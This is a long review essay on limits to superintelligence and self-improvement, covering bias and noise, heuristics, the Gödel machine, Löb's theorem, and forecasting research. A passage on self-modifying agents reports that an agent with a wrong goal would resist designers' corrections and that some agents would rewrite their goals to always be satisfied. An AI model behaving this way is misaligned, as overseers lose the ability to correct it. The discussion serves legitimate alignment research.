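Some limits would apply to a superintelligence however it reasoned. Genewein and colleagues list several from physics. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Physics also limits how fast matter can compute and how much information a finite region with finite energy can contain. Building things takes time and materials even when the design is perfect. Brains are subject to the same limits, which restrict how far ahead of people a machine could get but don't show that people are close to reaching them.

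Other limits come from mathematics. For some problems, the computation needed for an exact answer grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent and sufficiently rich system of mathematical rules leaves some statements undecided, and no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. These results are often less restrictive than they sound, because many limits on computation concern the worst case, and approximate methods may do well on the cases that arise in practice. Genewein and colleagues therefore don't think the list of limits can settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

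Missing information is a more everyday limit, and Dominitz and Manski show how to calculate its size. If 60 percent of people answer a survey and half of them say yes, the true share of yes answers could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, because the people who didn't answer might all have said no or all have said yes. The width of this range equals the share of people who did not answer. Surveying a million people instead of a thousand doesn't narrow it if 40 percent still don't reply. Election polls in the United States commonly have response rates below 2 percent, which makes the range more than 98 percentage points wide for anyone who assumes nothing about the people who didn't respond.

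A reasoner can narrow the range only with another kind of data, such as official records, or with an assumption about the missing answers. Dominitz and Manski see no indication that current machine learning will outperform people at choosing such assumptions. That is a judgment about present methods, but the width of the range follows from arithmetic and applies to every reasoner. A machine that was better at finding other records would narrow the range without better assumptions.

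### Simple rules on small samples

In *Homo Heuristicus*, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that a reasoner can often do better by ignoring some of its information or weighing it less carefully, even when using all of it would take no extra time or effort. Their evidence concerns heuristics, which are simple rules of thumb that ignore part of the information.

One such rule is tallying. To guess which of two schools has the higher dropout rate, a person counts the clues that point to each school, weighting them equally. With another rule, take-the-best, the person checks the clues in order of their past reliability and decides by the first one on which the schools differ. Both rules compete with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that uses past cases to calculate the best weight for each clue.

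Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of the three methods on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. In each, the researchers fitted the methods to part of the data and tested them on the rest. Regression fitted the known cases best but was the least accurate on new ones. Take-the-best predicted most accurately, although it used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for the others. This surprised experienced decision theorists, who had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

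This can happen because squared error depends on variance as well as bias. Variance here means how much a method's predictions would change if it had learned from a different sample. Tallying is biased because it treats all clues as equally important, but its variance is low because it has no weights to estimate. Regression can weight clues differently, but in a small sample it also fits chance patterns that won't recur. Earlier research found that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, the clues overlap and there are no more than about ten cases per clue. With eight clues, that means about 80 cases or fewer.

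*Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes the further claim that most people use such heuristics. The comparison of heuristics with regression doesn't depend on that psychological claim. But the comparison is limited, because regression is not the best possible alternative. A method that began with equal weights and changed them only as evidence accumulated might combine the advantages of both approaches.

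A machine can use simple rules too, so these results don't give people an advantage. They do show that removing a bias can make a reasoner less accurate if the replacement is noisier. How much bias is worth keeping also depends on how much data there is. A system that has seen a million loan applications can estimate the weight of each clue well and has little reason to tally. For rare events such as financial crises, the record is short, so even a machine would need strong assumptions.

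Sotala makes a related point about mental modules. In general, a problem has infinitely many possible solutions, and a system with no built-in expectations would get lost among them. Specialized modules are effective because they assume certain regularities and exploit them. A superintelligence made of such modules would have many biases, in the sense of built-in assumptions, and would do well as long as the regularities held.

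### Heuristics as the best use of limited computation

Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument would hold even if thinking took no time or computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the fact that it takes both. Chess has an optimal sequence of moves, but no mind or computer can find it, so calling a player irrational for missing it sets an impossible standard. Lieder and Griffiths instead use bounded optimality, a standard from AI research. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if it performs at least as well as any other program the machine could run, so some program always meets the standard.

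A bounded-optimal program may make systematic errors. If an exact calculation takes an hour and the decision is due in a minute, a shortcut that usually gives a slightly low answer can be the best available choice. That shortcut is biased compared with unlimited reasoning, even if the machine could have done nothing better in a minute.

Other biases arise when people use a strategy on a task it does not suit. Some researchers explain the gambler's fallacy this way. People expect tails to be more likely after a run of heads, which is wrong for coins but may come from strategies adapted to other environments. An experimenter may also misjudge what people are trying to achieve, and count a sensible answer to a different question as an error.

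The framework builds models of thinking on the assumption that people use their limited resources well. It doesn't prove that any particular bias is efficient. Lieder and Griffiths treat the limits as fixed, and note that a large enough change in them may require a new analysis. A thousandfold increase in computing power would be such a change, and many shortcuts that are best for a brain would no longer be best for a machine with that much power.

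### Which biases more computation removes

A simple model separates the biases that more computation can correct from those it can't. A thinker begins with a rough first guess, *s*. Each step of thought closes half the remaining distance to *t*, the answer that the thinker's information and assumptions support. If the true value is *v*, the bias after *n* steps is

bias = (*t* − *v*) + (*s* − *t*)/2ⁿ

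The second term comes from stopping early, and it shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. The first comes from wrong assumptions or unrepresentative data and doesn't contain *n* at all. The following estimates show both effects when the true value is 100:

| Steps of thought | Sound information (*s* = 20, *t* = 100) | Flawed information (*s* = 170, *t* = 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 170 |
| 1 | 60 | 130 |
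| 2 | 80 | 110 |
| 3 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 95 | 95 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 90.1 |

Every step improves the answer if the thinker's information is sound, but if the information is flawed, the thinker happens to be exactly right after three steps and further thought makes the answer worse. More computation moves a reasoner's answer closer to what its premises imply, which helps only if it also moves the answer closer to the truth.

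Unlimited computation doesn't necessarily remove bias in a reasoner's premises. AIXI with a dogmatic prior is the extreme case, and a survey with missing replies is a more ordinary one. Suppose 60 percent of people reply to a survey and half of them say yes. An analyst who assumes that the rest would answer the same way reports 50 percent. If only 30 percent of the rest would have said yes, the true figure is 42 percent. Neither a faster computer nor a larger survey with the same response rate would remove this 8-point error.

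The same reasoning applies to language models. Training rewards a model for predicting human writing, so where the writing contains a systematic error, a better predictor will reproduce the error more faithfully. Extra thinking time should therefore reduce the biases that come from quick shortcuts but leave most of those learned from the training data. Experiments on AI models can test this prediction. If a system already has evidence against one of its assumptions, however, more thought may reveal the conflict and change *t* itself.

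Faster hardware reduces the bias from stopping early only if the program uses the extra speed to take more steps. For that to happen, either the developers or the system itself must change the stopping rule. A system that can modify itself can therefore use its speed advantage to become more accurate.

### Two judges and their copies

A reasoner that reduces its bias can become less accurate if it adds enough noise. Suppose two judges estimate the same quantity. Judge A's estimates are too high by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Judge B's estimates have no bias and a standard deviation of 15. A's average squared error is 10² + 5² = 125 and B's is 0² + 15² = 225, so the biased judge is better for a single estimate.

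Copying changes the comparison. If *n* copies of a judge with bias *b* and spread *s* each make an estimate, and the random parts of their errors have a correlation of *r*, the squared error of the average is

*b*² + *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

For nine copies this gives:

| | One judge | Nine copies, independent errors | Nine copies, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (bias 10, spread 5) | 125 | 103 | 114 |
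| Judge B (bias 0, spread 15) | 225 | 25 | 125 |

If the errors are independent, B's copies are far better than A's, and three copies of each are enough to put B ahead. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine copies of B do no better than one copy of A. With nine copies, B is better only if the correlation is below about 0.44. Adding more copies raises this threshold, but never above 0.5.

Copies of one program can share random errors as well as biases. For example, all the copies might misread the same ambiguous sentence in one case and a different one in the next. These mistakes have no consistent direction across cases, so they don't count as bias, but averaging the copies' answers can't remove them.

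Being unbiased also helps when errors add up over many decisions. If each judge sets 100 separate budgets, with independent errors from one budget to the next, A's total will be too high by about 1,000. B's total will typically be off by about 150, because many of the errors cancel out. An organization that cares about the total is therefore better off with the unbiased judge, B, although A is still the better choice for someone who needs one good estimate.

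There is no need to choose if A learns the true values in a few past cases, because A can then estimate the bias and subtract it, leaving a squared error of little more than 25. A steady bias is therefore one of the easiest errors to fix when outcomes become known. If outcomes stay unknown for decades or forever, the bias may go unnoticed.

Low bias and copying can therefore reduce error much more together than separately. Replacing A with B raises the squared error of a single judgment by 100 points, and using nine independent copies of A lowers it by only 22, but doing both lowers it by 100. A system that can run many copies with largely independent errors should accept a lot of noise to remove a bias, while a person who has to decide alone from a few cases may do better to keep the bias.

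## What theory says about systems that modify themselves

A system that finds a fault in its own reasoning has to judge the repair with the same faulty reasoning. Self-modification is therefore an advantage only if the system can usually tell good changes from bad ones. Theorists have studied when a system could do this and modeled how quickly good changes might follow one another.

### The Gödel machine

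*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets the strictest standard for self-modification. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how statements in arithmetic can refer to themselves.

The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, possibly a mediocre one, that acts in the world, and a proof searcher that looks for improvements. The searcher works from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. They describe how the hardware moves from one step to the next, the resources that actions use, which inputs count as rewards, what the designers know about the environment, and the machine's own starting code. They also include the rules of arithmetic and probability, and a utility function, which is a formula for what the machine should maximize,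 such as its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

The searcher tests programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs less time. Suppose these programs use only two kinds of instruction, so each extra instruction halves a program's share of the time. A program of ten instructions gets about a thousandth of the total. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the searcher will finish the proof within about two million steps. If the program were ten instructions longer, the wait would be about a thousand times longer.

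When the proof searcher has a candidate rewrite, it looks for a proof that running the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. If it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

If the machine keeps its current program, it may find a better rewrite later. For example, suppose it has 100 days left and earns 10 points a day. It has found a rewrite that earns 12 points a day but deletes the proof searcher. If the machine waits, after ten days the searcher will find a rewrite that earns 20 points a day. Switching now would earn 1,200 points, and waiting would earn 100 + 1,800 = 1,900, so the machine should wait. If the first rewrite kept the searcher, adopting it would earn 120 + 1,800 = 1,920 points, so the machine should switch now. By Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, any rewrite the machine adopts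 has higher utility than waiting for its searcher to find another.

The machine cannot observe its whole state, even with complete access to its code. Some values, such as the pointer to the instruction it is running, change whenever it tries to read them. The machine can sometimes deduce these values by analyzing its code.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function as a formula and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, in which case the machine can give a valid proof that a rewrite would be useful even though it wouldn't be in the real environment. This resembles AIXI's problem with a bad starting assumption, except that here the designers wrote the assumption down as an axiom.

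The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve, because it applies only to rewrites that the machine adopts, and there may be none. As Schmidhuber acknowledges, Gödel's results mean that some useful rewrites may have no proof, and a real machine will also miss those whose proofs are too long to find in time. Simple cases may be easy, such as proving that doubling a subroutine's speed will save more than the little time the change takes. For rewrites that are neither this simple nor known to be unprovable, nobody usually knows in advance whether a proof exists.

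Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either. But engineers adopt most software improvements because the new version did better in tests, and they rarely have proof that it will do better in future. A machine that required proof would miss many of the improvements that people make.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Proof is also difficult when an agent must decide whether to approve another reasoner. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) considers agents that approve building very similar agents, which build similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent takes an action only if its system of axioms and rules, T, proves that the action is good, and the agent aims to build a faster successor that also uses T.

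The agent can't check each of the successor's future decisions, because working them all out in advance would remove the reason for building it. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list this kind of problem under the name "Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that people could predict minds smarter than their own. The agent needs a general argument, and the obvious one goes like this:

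1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is good.
2. So T proves that whatever the successor does is good.
3. So whatever the successor does is good.

The step from 2 to 3 requires the agent to prove, within T, that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. It says that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. If T could prove that implication for every statement P, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1.

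Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Adding the axiom "P is false" to T gives a larger system that can prove that T does not prove P. But if T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The larger system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

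The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, if T can prove that the weaker system's theorems are true. That successor can in turn approve only a successor with an even weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before. An agent that planned a thousand such rewrites would need to start with a formal system a thousand levels stronger than the one it ended with.

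The obstacle seems to affect the Gödel machine too. To prove that a faster proof searcher is worth having, the machine would often need to establish that the rewrites it finds later will be good, which depends on its own theorems being true.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways for agents to approve equally strong successors in simple logical settings. They left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, as any agent in the real world must. The methods don't carry over directly because new evidence can lower a probability, whereas in logic a new axiom never overturns an old theorem.

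Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014) describes a different problem, the procrastination paradox, which arises when an agent trusts its successors too freely. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but any day will do. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Since it trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed and does nothing. Each later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

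Another solution is to keep part of the system fixed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about the tiling work imagined an AI that could change its beliefs but not its thinking and decision procedures. Such a system could not break itself by rewriting those procedures, but the commenter acknowledged that this restriction might keep it from becoming very intelligent. Ordinary learning works roughly like this, since a fixed procedure updates the rest.

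The most practical alternative is to test changes instead of proving them. Yudkowsky argues that testing does not suit changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that interprets the system's goals, because every change adds its own separate risk. If each change has a 0.1 percent chance of an undetected fatal fault, the chance of at least one such fault in 1,000 changes is

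1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Showing through testing that a self-modification has at most a 0.1 percent risk of failure takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, at 95 percent confidence. A modification proven safe carries no such risk if the proof's axioms are true. Testing works much better when faults are visible and the system can return to an earlier version.

Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Recent software agents inspired by the Gödel machine keep the rewrites that score well on coding tests, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential to improve itself further.

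People disagree about whether the logical problem matters for real systems. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one critic objected that the work used only one of perhaps ten billion possible models of a future AI, so it was very unlikely to apply to the one that people eventually build. Yudkowsky defends the work with an analogy to chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with infinite computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't explain even that would be confused about chess. The analogy supports studying the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem would stop a system that relied on tests and probabilities, as people do when they trust their own future judgment.

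### Which agents would change their goals

A successor may be competent and still pursue something else. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked which agents would choose to change their own goals. Their example is a chess-playing agent that receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates its options:

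| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts its future actions from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Its current way of choosing (a version that uses its changed way behaves the same) | Changes its goals to ones that are always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its current goals | Its current way of choosing | Sees no difference between changing itself and not, so it may damage itself |
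| Realistic | Its current goals | Its changed way of choosing | Makes only harmless changes |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug because every position will then count as a win. The realistic agent predicts that it would stop trying to win if its utility function changed, which its current utility function rates as a bad outcome. Everitt and colleagues prove that all the best strategies for a realistic agent avoid such changes, so the designers don't need to punish self-modification. The agent can still make useful changes, such as running the same decisions on faster code.

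The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do and always picks the best action. It covers changes to the agent's goals, but not tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. A realistic agent is also not always what its designers want. If they gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If it was supposed to keep learning what they want, or to explore unfamiliar options, it may rewrite itself to stop, because both can look bad by its current standard.

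### How small errors can grow

Real agents don't always pick the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extended the theorem to agents that come close. Their agent can earn up to one point per step and discounts the future, so that a point one step later is worth only γ times as much. The most it can collect, in discounted terms, is 1/(1 − γ). At the start, its choices fall short of the best possible total by at most a small amount, ε. If it can modify itself, the expected loss from step *t* onward can be as large as

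min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the best possible total is 100. If ε is 0.1, the agent starts within 0.1% of that total. The possible loss grows to 0.27 points after 100 steps, about 15 after 500, and the full 100 after about 690. The loss can grow this large because the agent discounts future rewards. At the start, a loss of 15 points 500 steps later counts as only a tenth of a point, so the agent may accept a change that will cause it.

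More accurate choices delay the problem but don't remove it. Reducing the error ε tenfold, to 0.01, moves the point of possible total loss from about step 690 to about step 920. Only an agent with no error is safe, which is the case Everitt and colleagues studied.

Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.001 points per step, it can lose at most 0.2 points, whether it runs for one step or a thousand and whether or not it can modify itself. The same holds, with different formulas, for errors in its beliefs about the world and for too much impatience. Such an agent keeps its slightly wrong standard and makes no change that looks worse by it.

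These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate so badly. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that no human operator corrects it. When future utility is discounted as the agent discounts it, the total loss is never more than ε. The loss is serious if the designers care about the distant future and included discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

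### Whether it would remain one system

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) questions whether a system that can change everything about itself, including the criteria for what counts as the same system, is still the same system afterward. For ordinary software, people settle this from outside the system, using version histories and other records.

Perrier represents the system's states as vectors and uses three operators, which are rules that turn one vector into another. *U* updates the system, *D* tells its parts apart, and *R* produces its description of itself from those distinctions. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. If *U* and *D* commute, the system can change without losing the distinctions between its parts. If they don't, *U* and *R* usually don't commute either, so the system's description of its new state doesn't match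 an updated version of its old description.

In weak self-modification, some part of the structure commutes with all three operators and can serve as the system's identity. In strong self-modification, the update disturbs every part that *D* distinguishes. Perrier concludes that in general nothing then guarantees the system's identity, so whether it is still the same system depends on what an observer chooses to hold fixed.

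A system can meet the definition of strong self-modification and still have a possible criterion of identity. Suppose a system has four parts, and its update swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The update disturbs every part but leaves each pair fixed as a unit. If the system's self-description just lists its parts, each pair commutes with all three operators and could secure the system's identity. Perrier's theorem therefore narrows the possible criteria of identity, but eliminating them all requires further assumptions.

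Perrier also argues that superintelligence requires the greatest possible adaptability and therefore involves strong self-modification. But a system with a fixed core could still far exceed human performance, and Perrier finds that existing self-modifying programs keep some fixed structure. A series of programs could also outperform people whether or not they count as one system. Their identity matters more for promises, values and responsibility, which assume that the same system persists.

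### A model of compounding research

None of these results covers how fast a self-improving system would improve. A simple growth model addresses this with one number, *r*, the number of times capability doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Capability here means something measurable, such as how much useful work a program does with a given amount of computing power. Under the model's assumptions, AI does the research at a pace proportional to its capability.

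Each doubling of capability then requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each successive doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. The system also works twice as fast after each doubling. Dividing one by the other shows how long each doubling takes compared with the last:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

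| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 53.5 years | No limit |
| 1 | As long as the last | 10 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

The last column is the sum of a geometric series. For *r* = 1.2 it is 1/(1 − 0.89), or about 9.2 times the time taken by the first doubling. Because this total is finite, capability would become infinite in a finite time, which is the original mathematical meaning of "singularity". Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and note that in finite systems friction usually slows it long before then, producing an S-shaped curve.

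Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With *r* = 0.7, a system keeps improving itself forever, but ever more slowly, so self-improvement alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion. An explosion does not require better reasoning, however, because if a program becomes twice as efficient, its owner can run twice as many copies on the same hardware, and the extra copies may do the additional research.

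### What the model leaves out

In the model, *r* is constant. But if the easiest ideas are found first and *r* falls by 0.05 with each doubling, a system whose *r* starts at 1.2 will stop speeding up after about four doublings.

It also treats research as only thinking. AI researchers need chips to run their experiments, and a tenfold increase in ideas helps less if the laboratory can test only as many as before. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and new chips require factories and electricity. Copies may also duplicate one another's work. Under Amdahl's law, research can't go more than ten times faster if people still have to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, however capable the machines become.

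Much of recent growth also comes from outside the loop. Besides the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies the computing power available per dollar by about 1.5 each year and that spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5. Together, the three multiply to about 11 per year. If AI researchers made algorithms improve twice as fast, the algorithm factor would rise to 9 and the total to about 34. Hardware and spending would respond more slowly because they depend on manufacturing and investment.

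The measure of capability may not match what people mean by intelligence. Genewein and colleagues note that if each equal step in ability takes a larger multiple of computing power, even exponential growth in computing power may improve machines' abilities only slowly.

### Thorstad's objection and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad is a prominent critic of the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) mainly objects that the idea rests on assumptions about growth that have too little support. Such growth would be extraordinary, so its defenders need strong evidence for it.

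Thorstad gives several reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find. In the chip industry, for example, keeping up the usual pace of improvement came to take about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Progress in one part of a system stalls when another part becomes a bottleneck, and physical resources limit growth. Large increases in computing power have often brought modest gains. In chess, each doubling adds a roughly constant number of rating points.

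The paper also examines two well-known defenses of the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) relies on the premise that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Bostrom describes the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making progress, and gives reasons why the difficulty might be low. Thorstad concludes that neither defense overcomes the case for skepticism. For instance, a machine might make one large jump by finding a missing insight, but an explosion requires gains that continue for many rounds.

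In the growth model, *r* can be greater than 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find, which partly answers the point about ideas. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while yearly research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If total effort grew at about the same rate as yearly effort, *r* for chips was roughly 5. Progress did not explode because faster chips did not design the next generation by themselves, so research effort depended mainly on how many people the industry employed. The chip figure can't simply be applied to AI research, but it shows that rising difficulty alone does not settle the question.

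Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, address the same objections for AI algorithms. They argue that past returns to research suggest the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. They also identify possible ways around the time needed to train models and the cost of experiments. The weakest part of their case is its reliance on past returns, which came while the supply of chips for experiments was growing rapidly and may be a poor guide to progress without that growth.

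Genewein and colleagues accept Thorstad's point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, but reply that the automation of AI research has only just begun and nobody knows when the frictions will take hold. They therefore recommend tracking the frictions with measurements. A single speed-up, such as the one the evaluator METR measured at Anthropic in 2026, can't establish that *r* is above 1, because handing more of the research to machines speeds it up for a while even if returns are diminishing. Stronger evidence would be a series of doublings that kept getting shorter after machines had taken over the research, while the supply of chips stayed the same.

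## What studies of human judgment say bias reduction is worth

Some people make smaller systematic errors than others, and training can reduce a person's errors. Researchers can therefore measure how much accuracy improves as bias falls, within the range of bias found in people. Forecasting tournaments provide some of the best data, because every question eventually gets an answer.

### Why superforecasters did better

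From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agency IARPA sponsored tournaments in which thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of world events. One question in 2011 was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year. A research team called the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probability that warned them about biases such as overconfidence and the neglect of base rates (how often similar events happen). The project also assigned some forecasters to teams that could debate their members' forecasts. Each year it named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year.

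The project used the Brier score, the squared error from the coin-toss example. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Thirty days before the outcomes, superforecasters averaged 0.08, trained teams 0.14 and untrained individuals 0.19.

Satopää and colleagues used their bias-information-noise model to explain such gaps. In the model, many signals point toward or away from an event, and the event happens if their sum is above zero. Each forecaster relies on an estimate of that sum. Bias is how far these estimates are too high or too low on average. Information is how much they vary with the true sum, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience. Noise is the remaining variation. Nobody can tell the three apart in a single forecast, but they produce different patterns across many questions.

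The value of removing one kind of error depends on how much of the others remains. The researchers therefore calculated each component's contribution in all six possible orders and took the average. The results, as percentages of the comparison group's error, are:

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
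| Training, for teams | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| Teaming, for untrained people | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 14.0 |
| Teaming, for trained people | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 | 33.3 |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0 | 8.1 | 23.5 | 46.6 |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' lead over either group, lower bias for about 30 percent, and better information for a little under 20 percent. The project designed its tutorial to remove biases, but more than 80 percent of its benefit came from lower noise.

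The figure for bias is the least certain. Satopää and colleagues put the probability that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams at 73 percent, but were virtually certain that superforecasters were less noisy. The split is also approximate, because the model implies that superforecasters' error was 33 percent lower than trained teams', while their actual scores were about 43 percent lower.

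### Removing one error at a time

An average over six orders doesn't show what would happen if a forecaster lost one kind of error and kept the rest, which is the test of how much a property accounts for. The model includes a formula for the expected Brier score that can answer this. Applying it to the average estimates for untrained individuals and superforecasters gives:

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
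|---|---|
| Untrained individual | 0.245 |
| The same, without bias | 0.210 |
| The same, without noise | 0.148 |
| The same, without bias or noise | 0.132 |
| Untrained individual with a superforecaster's information | 0.229 |
| Superforecaster | 0.130 |
| Superforecaster without bias or noise | 0.101 |

These scores are higher than the actual ones, so the differences between rows are more useful than the scores themselves. Removing bias alone lowers an untrained person's error by 14 percent, and removing noise alone lowers it by 40 percent. Without either, the untrained person would do about as well as a superforecaster despite knowing much less. Better information helps little on its own because so much noise remains. Removing superforecasters' remaining bias and noise would lower their error by more than a fifth.

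Noise in a forecaster's judgments can reduce accuracy more than information improves it. The status quo changed on about 20 percent of these questions. Someone who knew that figure and gave it as the answer to every question would have scored 0.16, better than the untrained individuals' 0.19 (lower is better).

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that averaging twelve independent judgments reduces noise, measured as a standard deviation, to 29 percent of that in a single judgment. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging of people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information.

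All these results depend on a narrow definition of bias. Satopää and colleagues use the word only for a general tendency to put the probability of change too high or too low. They count overconfidence as noise, because random scatter pushes forecasts too close to 0 or 100 percent. A bias whose direction varies between questions would also look like noise. For example, people who favor their own country's prospects might overestimate the chance of change on one question and underestimate it on the next. Most psychologists would call both errors cognitive biases, so lower bias in the ordinary sense probably accounts for more than 30 percent of the superforecasters' lead.

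### Training against bias

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) found that a single training session can reduce bias for at least two months. Psychologists had long doubted that a short course could make people less biased outside the classroom. Training with a computer game reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two months or more later. Training with a video reduced it by at least 19 percent both times. The comparison suggests that the games did better because they gave players practice and personal feedback. People also improved on kinds of problem that the training had not covered.

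These percentages come from tests of bias, not tests of accuracy. Suppose bias makes up a quarter of someone's mean squared error. If training cuts the bias by 30 percent, the squared bias falls by 51 percent and the mean squared error by only about 13 percent.

In a later field experiment, business students made a decision instead of taking a test. They worked on a case about whether a team should race, a reckless choice that looked attractive to anyone who considered mainly the evidence for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* reports that students who had already played a debiasing game were 29 percent less likely to choose to race and wrote fewer arguments for racing. The effect on their decisions was as strong after six weeks or more as after 11 days. Better students might have signed up for earlier training, but the effect remained when the researchers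 compared only students who trained one day before the case with those who trained one day after it. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* acknowledges that this is a single field experiment.

Longer courses may have larger effects. Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, found that a semester-long class reduced four biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, for up to 16 months. An effect of that size would put the average trained student ahead of roughly 79 percent of untrained ones. The class did not reduce the gambler's fallacy.

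Paying people to try harder helps much less. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered very large rewards to some of 1,236 college students in Nairobi for correct answers on four kinds of bias problem, including anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate). Those students took 40 percent longer but did only slightly better, if at all. This fits the idea that extra thought can't correct a wrong premise. But a fast machine could have far more than 40 percent extra thinking time, and the students may have used theirs to repeat the same reasoning.

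### Why simple formulas beat experts

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and formulas usually do at least as well. Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found that the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 percent.

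The formulas need not be good ones. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports how well several methods predicted outcomes in five studies. One method fits a formula to an expert's own past judgments and then uses the formula in place of the expert. Another gives each clue a random weight, as long as the clue counts in the right direction. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, where 1 is perfect:

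| What they predicted | Expert | Formula copied from the expert | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
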